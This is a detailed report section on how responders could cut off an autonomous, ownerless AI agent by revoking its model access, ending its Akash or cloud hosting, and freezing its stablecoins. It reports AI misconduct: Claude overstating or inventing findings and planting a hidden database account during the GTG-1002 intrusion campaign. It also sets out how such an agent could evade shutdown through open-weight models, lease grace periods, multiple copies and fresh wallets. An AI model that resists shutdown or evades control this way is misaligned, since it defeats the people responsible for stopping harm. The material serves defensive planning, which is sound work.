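Some operators hold so many accounts that banning them one at a time achieves little. Anthropic alleges that people affiliated with Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data for Alibaba's own models, a practice known as distillation. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second set. The company now tries to identify the organisation behind such traffic and act against all its accounts at once. An agent on a small budget is unlikely to have thousands of accounts, but it may buy access from a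 reseller that does.

### How long detection and bans have taken

Providers seldom publish both the date misuse began and the date they banned the last account. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and, over the next ten days, banned accounts as it identified them while investigating the campaign's extent. It gives no date for the first misuse, so the ten days cover only its response.

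Even that was slow compared with the agent. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude took two to six hours and needed 5 to 20 minutes of human attention. If an account had stayed open for all ten days, Claude could have carried out at least 40 such thefts in a row. The bans also didn't necessarily remove the attackers from networks they had already entered. Claude had created a hidden user account in one victim's database, and Anthropic found evidence that the group passed its access on to other teams.

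The 2026 cases suggest that operators can keep their access for weeks or longer. One attacker in Anthropic's report used a stolen customer key for about three weeks, and another used several stolen keys in a month-long campaign, so revoking one key may not be enough. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity it found to the first week of July 2026. OpenAI announced the disruption on 30 September, so the campaign lasted at most thirteen weeks.

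An Iranian operation may have lasted much longer. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that its operators used ChatGPT to edit articles and pitch them to news outlets under false names. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, and OpenAI announced on 8 October that it had banned the accounts. The publication dates only suggest how long the accounts were in use.

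All these operators were trying to hide. An agent with a well-known social account and a public wallet should be easier to find, especially if a responder has already collected the evidence. No published case seems to show a provider cutting off an irrevocable agent after such a request, so any estimate of how long it would take is a guess. Most of the delay would probably come from confirming which account to close.

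### Moving to an open-weight model

The main limit on revocation is that an agent can switch to an open-weight model. The developer of such a model can stop offering the files but can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

The agent may not have to run the model itself. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026), a speculative design for agents that carry out dead people's wishes, points out that companies already sell access to open-weight models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. Such a company can still refuse a customer, but it may have little more than a payment address to recognise them by. If it does refuse, any other company may offer the same model.

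Running a large model privately requires a lot of hardware. The memory needed for the weights alone is

M = N × b

where N is the number of parameters and b is the number of bytes that each one takes up. At two bytes each, 500 billion parameters need 1,000 gigabytes, or thirteen graphics processors with 80 gigabytes apiece. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces this to 250 gigabytes and four processors, usually with some loss of quality. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. An agent would have to rent these machines, and their owners could refuse it as well.

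How much the agent loses depends on its work. An agent that posts jokes may need only a small model, and its followers might not notice the change. A weaker model matters more on long tasks because small differences in reliability accumulate. Suppose a task needs 100 correct actions in a row. A model that gets each action right 99 percent of the time completes the task in about 37 percent of attempts, while one that gets each right 97 percent of the time completes it in only about 5 percent. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the difference is usually smaller. But a weaker model still tends to reduce an agent's income and increase its spending on failed attempts, the two sides of Qu and colleagues' break-even condition.

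During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude, a strong hosted model, frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results. Such errors would probably hinder an agent more if it moved to a less reliable model and had no one to check its work.

*Personality Self-Replicators* said in early 2026 that only the most sophisticated models could run long-lived agents, but expected open ones to catch up. Anthropic's allegations about Moonshot and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies that publish open-weight models, are some evidence that a gap remained, but little evidence of its size. Anthropic says that both companies secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude in mid-2026, and that DeepSeek selected users of coding agents for this. They may have done so because Claude did this work better, but they also saved Claude's answers for training,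 which may have been their main purpose. The allegations also come from a competitor.

How long revocation delays an agent depends on when hosted models became good enough for its work. If that was m months ago, and open models reach a given ability L months after hosted ones, revocation delays the agent by roughly L − m months, or not at all if m is larger than L. With a lag of six months, an agent whose work became possible a year ago could switch to an open model at once, while one that depends on a month-old ability would have to wait about five months. The lag varies between kinds of work, so a general benchmark gives only a rough idea of L.

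Distillation may shorten the lag. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in the Alibaba campaign between May and July 2026 and says they helped train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen model. Providers are trying to make this harder by hiding their models' intermediate reasoning, which is valuable training material. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that, in the company's own tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Distillers can still copy the final answers, so hiding the reasoning may slow distillation without ending it.

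Moving to another model can also make an agent less restrained. In the Central African Republic operation, Claude refused to provoke the security forces into action by naming real people as militants. Anthropic warns that such safeguards don't carry over when another company distils its model. An agent that loses Claude may become less capable but more willing to cause harm, and Anthropic will no longer see what it is doing.

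### The five questions for a model provider

1. Can the provider act? It can if it hosts the model and can identify the agent's account. A company that sells access to an open-weight model can refuse a customer too, but nobody can withdraw the model from everyone who has a copy.

2. Will it? Providers regularly ban accounts for clear abuse. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which were only a subset of its bans in that period. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over distillation. Having no owner may not break a provider's rules, so a responder should document the harm the agent is doing and not rely on the fact that nobody controls it.

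3. How fast? Revoking a known key should take minutes. Finding every account behind an operation took Anthropic up to ten days in the GTG-1002 case, and a reseller in between could add more time. A responder should ask the provider to preserve its records before it closes the account, since they may show which other services the agent uses.

4. What substitute exists? Another hosted model is the easiest one, and the harness may need only a new address and key. Providers can make this harder by warning each other, as OpenAI does when it shares technical signs of distillation campaigns. Anthropic can also require customers to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, and it bans those who fail. An agent with no person willing to act for it would struggle to pass. Open-weight models avoid these obstacles, at a cost in ability that depends on the agent's work.

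5. Who else is harmed? Closing an account that only the agent uses should affect few other people. Banning a reseller can interrupt the work of many customers who have done nothing wrong. Providers can also misjudge what a customer is doing. In two cases involving research on toxins, Anthropic concluded that the same work could lead to medicines or weapons and that software couldn't reliably tell which the researcher intended.

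## Cutting off the computers it runs on

An agent that loses its model can switch to another one only while its harness is still running on some computer. The owner of that computer can turn it off or unplug its network cable, even if the agent's program runs in an enclave that stops the owner from reading it. The chip's maker has less control, but it can stop vouching for the enclave so that other services refuse to trust it.

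A power cut may also destroy the agent's keys, because an enclave's working memory loses its contents when the machine loses power. The agent can resume later if it saved an encrypted copy of the keys or can get them again from a separate key service. Otherwise, nobody will ever be able to move the money in its wallet. A responder who hopes to compensate victims should find out how the agent stores its keys before asking for a shutdown.

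### Reporting an agent to an ordinary host

A responder needs the machine's network address and the times the agent used it. Public registers show which company holds the address, and the times matter because hosts move addresses between customers. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, shutdown by the host works well if the agent is visible on the open web and uses a typical hosting company.

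These companies give themselves wide powers. Akamai's *Acceptable Use Policy* allows it to delete content or suspend a service immediately, with advance notice only "where appropriate". Cloudzy, a small server host, says it typically identifies a possible violation from a report or its own monitoring, may suspend the account if the problem is severe, tells the customer why, and then discusses reinstatement. Google Cloud's *Acceptable Use Policy* expressly covers customers' use of AI agents, so a customer can't excuse a violation by saying that software committed it.

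An irrevocable agent may read the host's notice to the customer in its own email and move before the suspension takes effect. A responder should therefore ask the host to suspend first and notify afterwards, and to keep the disk and the account records. Even if the disk is encrypted, the records may show who paid, where the customer logged in from, and whether the same account rents other servers.

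*Personality Self-Replicators* also recommends that hosts look for servers that call language models frequently. This would also turn up many ordinary businesses, so it seems more useful for narrowing a search than as a reason to suspend anyone. According to the essay, some hosts offer small servers for free. An agent with no money could keep its harness running on one of these, but it would still need a model.

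### Renting a machine on Akash

A decentralized GPU marketplace replaces the cloud company with many independent hosts. Akash, which launched in 2020 and runs on its own blockchain, is a well-documented example. Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* sets out the procedure:

1. The customer, or tenant, writes a file listing the program, the hardware it needs and the highest acceptable price. The tenant posts this request to the blockchain with a deposit of at least about $5.
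2. The request stays open for about five minutes. Hosts' software bids on it automatically, usually within two minutes.
3. The tenant accepts a bid, which creates a lease at that price.
4. The tenant sends the host a manifest, a fuller description of the program and its settings. This goes directly to the host and not onto the blockchain. The program typically starts within a minute.
5. The deposit pays the host a little each time the blockchain adds a block, about every six seconds.
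6. The lease ends when the tenant closes it, the host closes it or the deposit runs out.

Since March 2026, Akash tenants have paid in ACT, a token worth about a dollar. They can get it by destroying some of Akash's own currency, AKT, or by paying with a credit card through Akash's website, the Console. Akash Network describes ACT as non-transferable. Circle and Tether can't freeze ACT, so they would have to freeze the agent's stablecoins before the agent converts them.

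The procedure requires a wallet but no proof of identity, though it leaves a better trail than renting from an ordinary cloud company does. The blockchain records each lease under both the tenant's address and the host's, so a responder who knows the tenant's address can look up the host's. If a program has a public web page, the page's URL also reveals the host because it contains the host's domain, according to Akash Network's *Providers & Leases*.

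The operator of a machine running an enclave doesn't have to recognise the agent to cut it off if a responder can supply the lease number. This weakens one of Hu and Rong's arguments. They write that the operator "literally cannot know what computation they are hosting", and ask how anyone can be accountable for behaviour they can't observe. The lease is harder to trace if the agent rents through a wallet that nobody has connected with it, or if a sympathiser rents the machine for it. The responder then has to follow the money from the agent's known wallet.

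### Who can end an Akash lease

The tenant who rents a machine can close the lease at any time. If the agent's maker rented the machine and still has the tenant's key, the maker can shut the agent down, even if it is advertised as unstoppable on its website.

A host can end its side of the lease with one command. Akash Network's *Lease Management* lists four reason codes for this: an unstable program or environment, planned decommissioning, an unspecified reason, and a tenant who didn't send the manifest in time. There is no code for abuse, so a host that evicts an agent for fraud would presumably choose "unspecified", and other hosts couldn't learn the reason from the public record.

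When a host closes a lease, Akash pauses that part of the deployment until the tenant sends a message reopening it to bids. An agent whose only copy has stopped can't send that message, so another copy or a person would have to. If the tenant closes the lease instead but leaves the deployment open, Akash automatically looks for a new host, so a maker who wants to end the agent should close the whole deployment.

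A change completed in June 2026 can delay an eviction. Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation* lets a tenant demand a grace period of one hour to 30 days. A host that has agreed to one must first publicly announce that it wants the machine back and by what deadline, and the blockchain rejects any attempt to close the lease before then. Akash designed this to give tenants time to move, and an agent could use it the same way. However, Akash Network's *Reclamation* explains that hosts don't offer a grace period unless they opt in, so a tenant who insists on one has fewer hosts to choose from.

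The blockchain can reject a message but can't keep a machine running, so a host that has agreed to a grace period could still switch the machine off. The host would risk some damage to its reputation and perhaps a claim from the tenant, though a court order would help against such a claim. After the host switched the machine off, the lease might still appear active on the blockchain even though the agent had stopped. The opposite can happen too, and Akash advises hosts to look for closed leases whose programs are still on their machines. The responder should therefore ask the host to check the machine itself.

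Hosts can also turn tenants away. Akash Network's *Operations* explains how to block particular container images, which are packaged programs. Akash Network's *Praetor (Provider Client) Funding* proposes a management tool that would let hosts refuse particular wallets. Both kinds of block need frequent updating, because a program is easy to repackage and a new wallet costs nothing. Each block also applies only to the host that sets it.

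Overclock Labs, the company that administers the core team's work on Akash, could help. Whoever runs the Console can refuse a customer there, and credit card records may identify a person. But a tenant can use the marketplace from the command line without the Console, and the documented ways of ending a lease don't include an order from the company. AkashChat, the network's hosted chat service, has stricter rules. Its *Terms of Service* prohibit spam, malware and illegal activity and let Akash Network suspend accounts, but they don't cover the programs on hosts' machines.

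### Other marketplaces and prepaid leases

Other marketplaces may differ. Hu and Rong describe io.net as a network that combines independent owners' graphics processors into clusters. They describe Phala, which hosts Spore.fun's agents, as a network that runs programs in enclaves on its members' machines. A responder should ask who operates the scheduler, the software that assigns programs to machines. If a company does, it may be able to stop the agent from getting a machine anywhere on that network. On networks that use enclaves, the responder should also ask who runs any key service. An agent that can't recover its keys can't use its old wallet or accounts, so a new machine is of little use to it.

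The same questions apply to identity checks and terms of use. A marketplace may require an account on its website but let anyone with a wallet use its blockchain, so a responder should find out which route the agent took.

Freezing the agent's wallet wouldn't affect a lease it had already funded, and Akash recommends that long-term services deposit enough for 30 to 90 days. A responder can calculate the hours left by dividing the remaining deposit by the price per block, then by 600, the approximate number of blocks per hour. If the lease has two months left, they need to approach the host as well.

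### What an agent has to earn

Running only the harness is cheap. Running a strong model as well is not, and the monthly cost of its graphics processors is

C = n × p × 720

where n is the number of processors, p is the hourly price of each, and 720 is the number of hours in 30 days. The 500-billion-parameter model described earlier needs four processors if compressed and thirteen if not.

The table uses illustrative round prices of $10 a month for a small server and $2 an hour for each processor. For the hosted model, it uses about $1 an hour, the rate Qu and colleagues cite for a cheap one. The first agent posts every half hour and works for a minute each time, while the second works continuously.

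| Agent | Server | Model | Monthly total | Needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts every half hour, hosted model | $10 | $24 | $34 | about $1 |
| Works continuously, hosted model | $10 | $720 | $730 | $24 |
| Runs a compressed model on four processors | $10 | $5,760 | $5,770 | $192 |
| Runs the full model on thirteen processors | $10 | $18,720 | $18,730 | $624 |

Each extra dollar in a processor's hourly price adds $2,880 a month for the compressed model and $9,360 for the full one. The table leaves out transaction fees, paid tools and failed attempts. Marketplaces advertise lower prices, and Akash Network claims savings of 70 to 85 percent over an Amazon service for running models. Allen and colleagues want more rigorous comparisons between decentralized and centralized services before anyone relies on figures like these.

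Very little is known about what agents earn. Qu and colleagues mention one that published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. If it earned that every week, it would have about $870 a month, enough to run continuously on a cheap hosted model. But at ten cents a post, it would have to publish nearly 58,000 posts a month to pay for the four-processor set-up. The money came through a publishing platform, which could close the account.

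An agent that can't buy model access from anyone has to earn about eight times as much to run its own compressed model. Savings can make up the difference for a while. The $50,000 that Truth Terminal received would pay for the four processors for almost nine months, if the agent could spend all of it on computers.

### Can agents obtain machines for themselves?

In a hypothetical example from *Personality Self-Replicators*, Alice tells her agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, it uses her cloud account to rent a server, install the harness and transfer its files. According to the essay, the technical steps are easy for current models. But Alice owns the account and can delete the new server in the morning. An agent with no owner has to open its own account or rent from someone who doesn't require an account, and then keep paying for the server.

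RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, covers these abilities. It measures obtaining resources separately from copying a model's weights, and it includes agents that only need access to a hosted model. In December 2025 the institute released newer scores for the third quarter of that year. Both sets of results are out of date because they predate the strongest current models.

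A high score on separate tasks also wouldn't show that an agent could survive. *Personality Self-Replicators* proposes a better test, in which an agent must open an account with a hosting service, fund it, start a copy there, and keep the copy active for a week. It also proposes measuring how often agents try to do this as well as whether they can, because an agent that is able to copy itself might never attempt it.

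Accounts from 2026 suggest that keeping an agent running is harder than launching one. None of the workers that Fortune Cat, the supposed Automaton, claimed to have launched was still running, though they may have been meant for short jobs. A project called Moltbunker advertised a network on which agents could copy themselves without a central gatekeeper. *Personality Self-Replicators* described it as probably a crypto scam that would never work, but predicted a working equivalent within about a year.

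Seizing machines may stop malware only temporarily if enough of the software or the people behind it remain out of reach. In 2021, law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized the servers of Emotet, a large malware network, and made arrests, but Emotet was spreading again within a year.

An agent with several live copies is harder to shut down completely, even if most hosts cooperate. Suppose an agent has copies on five hosts, and each host has a 90 percent chance of acting on a report. If the hosts decide independently, the chance that all five act is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. On Akash, a single deployment can use several hosts, so the responder should list every lease under the tenant's address before contacting any host.

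### Are permissionless networks already enough?

Hu and Rong argue that no platform can remove an agent from decentralized infrastructure, and that anyone can redeploy a removed agent elsewhere without permission. Qu and colleagues think the components of a fully self-sovereign agent already exist. Whether Akash has enough capacity depends on whether the agent needs to run only its harness there or its model too.

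Akash has plenty of room for a harness. In the first quarter of 2026 it had 11,690 virtual processors, of which tenants used only 2,420, according to figures from the crypto research firm Messari reported by TokenPost. An agent that calls a hosted model may need just one or two. Hu and Rong are probably right that an evicted agent of this kind could find another host, provided that a person or another copy of the agent is available to move it.

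Graphics processors are much scarcer. Messari counted an average of 334 available and 84 in use across 58 active hosts, far fewer than the "thousands of independent operators" that Hu and Rong imagine for decentralized infrastructure generally. Capacity had fallen by 57.5 percent, which implies roughly 790 processors in the previous quarter. AMBCrypto's *Akash AI model fuels AKT's 17% rally* (2026) later found 61 active hosts and 217 available processors. Akash had claimed more than 1,000 in its own summary of 2025. An agent that depended on this network for its model could lose its machine because the host left, even if nobody was trying to stop it.

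The totals don't show how many of these processors could run a strong model. *Akash Network*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, found many consumer-grade cards. The reviewers couldn't obtain any H100s or H200s, the Nvidia processors common in data centres, and when they requested some of the consumer cards, they waited for hours without receiving a bid. This was one team's attempt, and a low maximum price or unsuitable settings can also put off bidders. Still, an agent would face the same difficulties, and it would need several large processors that could work together.

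On this evidence, Akash could keep a small agent running but would be an unreliable place to run its model. Other networks may have more capacity, and a single well-stocked marketplace would change this conclusion. For now, a responder dealing with an agent on Akash will often do better to find out where it gets its model than to try to shut down its harness on one host after another.

### The five questions for a host

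1. Can the provider act? It can if it controls the machine and knows which server or lease to end. More than one company may qualify. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that some customers sublet parts of the clusters they rent, so the company above them may be able to cut off the agent too.

2. Will it? Ordinary hosts' terms allow them to act on abuse, and a report with addresses, times and evidence of harm gives them a reason to. Hosts on a marketplace decide individually. Money may influence them: with most of Akash's graphics processors idle in early 2026, a host there might struggle to replace a paying tenant, while a cloud company with a waiting list could do so at once.

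3. How fast? Ending a server or a lease takes minutes. Getting someone to read the report may take much longer, and Akamai and Cloudzy promise no particular response time in the policies above. A grace period on Akash can add up to 30 days.

4. What substitute exists? A harness can move to almost any small server, for a few dollars and within minutes if the agent has a copy ready. Its own model is harder to move. SemiAnalysis found that half the providers it asked for 64 H100s or H200s had sold out completely, although an agent would need fewer. Suppliers are numerous even so: viabandwidth's *State of GPU Cloud* (2026), a report from a commercial directory, counted 588 operators offering graphics processors in July 2026. Many of them may require an identity check or a bank card.

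5. Who else is harmed? Suspending one virtual server usually affects only the agent and the people who use it. Switching off a physical machine stops every customer on it, and a host that can't tell which machine holds the agent might have to switch off several. The responder should keep looking for the network address or lease number before asking for that.

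## Freezing its stablecoins

An agent needs money to move to another model or machine. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes agents paying for online services in stablecoins. The issuer can stop these payments without the agent's private key by making the token's contract reject them.

### How a freeze works

A wallet doesn't contain any tokens. The stablecoin's smart contract keeps a table of addresses and balances, and the wallet holds the private key that authorises payments from one line of the table. A payment to a supplier has three steps:

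1. The agent signs a request to move, say, 24 USDC from its address to the supplier's.
2. The contract looks for the agent's address on the issuer's list of blocked addresses.
3. If the address isn't there, the contract lowers the agent's balance and raises the supplier's. If it is, the contract rejects the request.

To freeze an address, the issuer adds it to the list. The agent keeps its key, and anyone can still see its balance, but it can't spend the tokens. Every computer that maintains the blockchain runs the same check, so the agent can't get around the freeze by connecting to a different one.

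The contract accepts changes to the list only from particular addresses. According to Circle's documentation for the USDC code, a role called the blacklister edits the list, and Circle controls the address that holds this role. In Tether's Ethereum contract, which the software company Alchemy reproduces in full, the contract's owner edits the list. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the owner is a group of key-holders. One of them submits a proposal on the blockchain to freeze an address, and the freeze takes effect only when enough of the others have approved it.

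| | USDC | USDT on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|
| Who can freeze an address | The blacklister, acting alone | The owner, after several key-holders approve |
| Can a frozen address send tokens? | No | No |
| Can it receive them? | No | Yes |
| Can the issuer destroy its tokens? | Not with the current code | Yes |
| Can the issuer stop all transfers? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the issuer change these rules? | Yes, by replacing the code behind the token | Yes, by redirecting the token to a new contract |

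If someone sends the agent USDC after a freeze, the payment fails and the sender keeps the money. USDT still arrives but can't be moved out, so customers and supporters who haven't heard about the freeze lose what they send.

Tether can also take the money away. One function in its contract sets a blocked address's balance to zero and reduces the total supply by the same amount. Another creates new tokens in Tether's own account, and Tether can send these to a victim or the police. USDC has no equivalent, because the companies or departments that Circle authorises to destroy tokens can destroy only their own.

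According to its access denial policy, Circle can block addresses on every blockchain where it issues USDC, but can't block individual tokens. An agent may have different addresses on different blockchains, so a responder should list all its addresses in the request.

### What persuades Circle and Tether to act

Circle's policy is not to freeze anyone's tokens, with two exceptions. It may freeze tokens if it decides that the security or reliability of its stablecoin network is at risk, for example if a thief has created tokens with a stolen key. It will also do so to comply with a law or with an order from a court or authority that has jurisdiction over it. CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets* describes a version of the policy that specifies US and French authorities. Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, gave a simpler account at a press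 conference in Seoul, saying that the company waits for a court order, according to Blockport's *Circle will not freeze USDC without court order*.

Tether is much more willing to act. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a law firm's guide, says that the company works with more than 340 law enforcement agencies in 65 countries and often freezes addresses before formal proceedings begin. It also freezes addresses based on its own analysis of suspicious transactions, without a request. According to *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026), Tether adopted a voluntary policy in 2023 of freezing addresses that the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, adds to its list. The same paper notes that issuers sometimes freeze tokens for technical reasons, as Circle did when it stopped supporting USDC on the Flow blockchain.

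Public sanctions account for few freezes. Wu and colleagues examined 2,113 frozen Ethereum addresses in detail and could match only 41 to OFAC's sanctions list. They found court records for another 139, and 461 had sent the zero-value transfers typical of a common phishing trick. They conclude that issuers start most freezes themselves. This conclusion may overstate how often issuers act on their own, since police requests are often private and courts sometimes seal their orders.

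A police officer with good evidence may be able to get an agent's USDT frozen by writing to Tether, but freezing its USDC will probably require going to court. Neither Tether nor Circle, which issues USDC, includes the lack of an owner in its published reasons for freezing, so whoever requests a freeze has to show theft, fraud, a sanctions violation or some other breach of the law.

### What the law requires of issuers

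The GENIUS Act became US law on 18 July 2025 and takes effect in January 2027 at the latest. According to Wu and colleagues, it requires permitted stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze or burn (destroy) tokens and to comply with lawful blocking orders.

*Seizure of Frozen Crypto Wallets on Circle*, another law firm's guide, quotes the Act's definition of a lawful order. A court of competent jurisdiction or an authorised federal agency must issue the order under federal law. The order must require the issuer to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of tokens, identify the tokens or accounts with "reasonable particularity", and be open to review or appeal. The definition doesn't require the order to name the person who controls the account, so an order could meet it even if no person does.

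The implementing rules were unfinished in 2026. U.S. Treasury's *GENIUS Act Regulations on Payment Stablecoin Issuance, Offer, and Sale* (2026) is a proposal covering section 3 of the Act, which limits who may issue, offer or sell stablecoins in the United States. Section 3 is important for Tether, which is based in El Salvador, because it bars US exchanges and similar companies from offering a foreign issuer's stablecoin unless the issuer can and will comply with lawful orders. Tether could ignore an order, but might then lose access to the US market.

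In the European Union, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires the issuer of a stablecoin tied to a single currency to be authorised as a bank or an electronic money institution, to hold reserves, and to redeem tokens at face value. These rules mainly protect token holders, but they also give a responder an identifiable company that must obey EU sanctions and national courts. Circle holds its EU authorisation in France, which probably explains why its policy mentions French authorities.

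### How many addresses the issuers have frozen

Tether was already freezing stablecoins routinely in 2021, when *CeFi vs. DeFi* counted the blocked addresses in both contracts. Blockport gives a recent count, and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) gives recent totals by value in its investigation *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say*.

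| Source | Coverage | USDC | USDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CeFi vs. DeFi* | Ethereum, to 2021 | 8 addresses | 449 addresses |
| Wu and colleagues | Ethereum, to August 2025 | 341 addresses, at least $108 million | 2,418 addresses, at least $1.41 billion |
| Blockport | To 2026 | 602 addresses | 2,886 addresses |
| ICIJ | To 2026 | At least 119 million USDC | About $4.7 billion, according to Tether |

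Sources disagree on how many addresses Circle has frozen. *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets*, by AMLBot, which sells compliance software, puts the total at about 372 in early 2026, far below Blockport's 602. The two counts may cover different blockchains or treat unfrozen addresses differently. Tether's $4.7 billion is its own figure for money it "helped freeze" and may include assets other than USDT.

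Tether freezes far more than Circle, according to every source. In the figures from Wu and colleagues, the value of frozen USDT is 13 times that of frozen USDC. Ethereum had about twice as much USDT as USDC in circulation in February 2026, so Tether froze roughly six times as much per dollar in circulation. Criminals may prefer USDT, but the companies' policies must account for some of the gap.

The largest recent freezes involved more money than any known agent could hold. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) reports that Tether froze $182 million linked to Venezuela's state oil company in January 2026, its largest freeze up to then. EMM Legal reports another freeze of more than $344 million in April. But Tether also freezes small wallets. In the data from Wu and colleagues, 250 of the 1,990 USDT addresses held some money but less than $1,000, so Tether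 wouldn't necessarily ignore an agent with a few thousand dollars.

### How long a freeze takes

Once an issuer decides to act, a freeze can take effect within minutes. Elem and Talmon studied emergency responses to hacks of crypto systems and found that containing the damage took a median of about 30 minutes where a few key-holders could act on their own. Councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and systems that needed a vote took days. In these emergencies the key-holders already wanted to act, so the 30-minute figure is a poor guide to how long it takes to convince them.

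Tether's approval process also adds a delay. Wu and colleagues identified 116 cases in which substantial sums left an address after one key-holder had proposed freezing it but before the others had approved. The median delay in these cases was 5.3 hours. The typical freeze may be quicker, since a long delay gives an address's owner more time to move the money. But anyone watching the blockchain can see the proposal, and 5 hours is plenty of time for an agent to move its tokens. A responder should ask Tether to have enough key-holders ready to approve the freeze as soon as one of them proposes it.

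A freeze is also an ordinary blockchain transaction, so it can fail like any other. Eight of Tether's freezes failed between October 2021 and February 2024 because the company set the limit on computation too low. Another was delayed for more than three hours because Tether offered too low a fee. Tether has offered much higher fees since the second half of 2023, so such delays should be less common now.

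By the time the freeze took effect, 7.3 percent of the USDT addresses and 18.7 percent of the USDC addresses were empty. Some owners may have spent the money in the normal course of business, and the USDC figure is based on only 123 addresses. Circle can freeze an address with a single transaction, so the higher USDC share is more likely to come mainly from waiting for a court order than from Circle's own procedure.

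### Disputes over slow, refused and mistaken freezes

A Wisconsin case shows what happens when a court does order a freeze. Around May 2025, someone using the name Lenora began messaging a man in Walworth County and eventually persuaded him to put his savings into a fake investment platform. In August a county court ordered Circle to freeze about 381,000 stolen USDC in a private wallet, and ICIJ reports that Circle did so immediately. The police didn't need to know who controlled the wallet, and they wouldn't need to know that to have an irrevocable agent's wallet frozen.

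Returning the money was harder. In December a judge ordered Circle to invalidate the frozen tokens and issue the same number to the sheriff's office. Circle said it couldn't, and prosecutors charged it with a misdemeanour for disobeying the order. Circle calls the charge meritless and disputes the court's jurisdiction.

Circle is right that its current code has no function for destroying tokens in somebody else's wallet. But according to its documentation, Circle can replace the code, and a tracing expert told ICIJ that the company could add the function this way. Circle has also told the court that it recently reached a general agreement with federal prosecutors on a different method. Some tokens would stay frozen permanently, and victims would apparently receive new ones. The GENIUS Act may not settle the Wisconsin dispute, because its definition covers orders issued under federal law and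 the Wisconsin order came from a state court.

Police and prosecutors also complain that Circle refuses to freeze anything without an order. A payment takes seconds, and a detective in Milwaukee County told ICIJ that he had seen more than a dozen cases in which Circle declined a request or the court order came too late. New York prosecutors suggested that Circle has a financial motive for not returning stolen money, because it earns interest on the reserves behind frozen tokens. At an assumed 4 percent, the reserves behind 119 million USDC would earn less than $5 million a year, which seems too little to explain the policy of a company worth $17 billion.

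Circle says its policy protects users from arbitrary or politically motivated interference. Gizmodo's *Circle CEO Addresses Lack of Stablecoin Freezes During Crypto Thefts* reports that critics asked why Circle hadn't intervened after a theft from the trading platform Drift in 2026. Gabriel Shapiro, a crypto lawyer, replied that he would have advised the company not to intervene. If Circle froze some stolen funds on short notice and not others, it might have to defend each choice in court.

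A court order doesn't guarantee that a freeze is justified. In March 2026 Circle froze 16 business wallets because of a sealed civil lawsuit in New York. One of them was a bridge, a contract that many people use to move tokens between blockchains. AMLBot says a manual check would have caught this, and that apparently nobody at the forensics firm, at Circle or in court made one. The Block's *Circle unfreezes one of 16 blacklisted USDC wallets following backlash* (2026) reports that Circle soon released one of the 16 after public criticism. That wallet belonged to a business called Goated.com.

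### What a freeze does to an agent's runway

Suppose an agent has $6,000, spends $24 a day and pays all its suppliers in USDC. The daily cost is the earlier estimate for an agent that works continuously on a cheap hosted model, and the balance is an assumption. Its runway in days is

R = (S − F + P) / (c − y)

where S is its savings, F is the amount frozen, P is credit it has already bought from suppliers, c is its daily cost, and y is the daily income it can still spend. The formula applies only while c is larger than y. An agent that earns more than it spends has no end date.

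The table assumes no prepaid credit. It also assumes that the agent can turn its other assets into USDC at no cost.

| Savings held in USDC | Still spendable after the freeze | Runway with no income | Runway with $10 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $0 | 0 days | 0 days |
| Half | $3,000 | 125 days | 214 days |
| None | $6,000 | 250 days | 429 days |

If the agent holds all its money in USDC, a freeze stops it as soon as its next bill is due, unless it has some income. With an income of $10 a day, it could still work for about ten hours a day. Prepaid credit, like a prepaid lease, also delays the shutdown, and $168 of credit would keep the agent running for another week.

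If half the agent's savings are in USDC, a freeze would leave it $3,000, enough to carry on for four months. The freeze would work much better if the agent also lost its hosted model. Running a compressed model on four rented processors costs about $192 a day, so the $3,000 would last less than 16 days.

Because an Automaton cuts back as its balance falls, a partial freeze might make this kind of agent less capable within days, even if the agent keeps running for months. The freeze might also lead the agent to look harder for money, so a responder should keep watching its accounts afterward.

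### What a freeze can't reach

Nobody issues ether or bitcoin, so no company can freeze them in the agent's wallet. The same is often true of a token the agent launched itself, depending on how the token's contract works. But if the suppliers accept only USDC, the agent has to sell these assets first, and Circle's freeze stops its old address from receiving the USDC.

Selling ether is cheap. If each sale cost 1 percent in fees and lost value, the 125-day runway would shrink by about a day. A fall in ether's price is a bigger risk, since a 30 percent drop would cut the runway to 87 days. An agent's own token could be far harder to sell, because few people may want it and each sale lowers the price of the rest.

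The agent can create a new address for free and receive USDC there, because the issuer's list won't include it. The frozen tokens stay at the old address. The agent then has to tell its customers and supporters where to send money, and a responder can read the same announcement. Transfers from the old wallet to the new one are also public.

Each new address may require another request, and the court order behind the request has to identify the accounts. A responder can ask the court to cover any address that receives money from those already named, but a judge may refuse an order that broad. An agent can create an address in less than a second, so it helps that Tether is willing to act without a court order.

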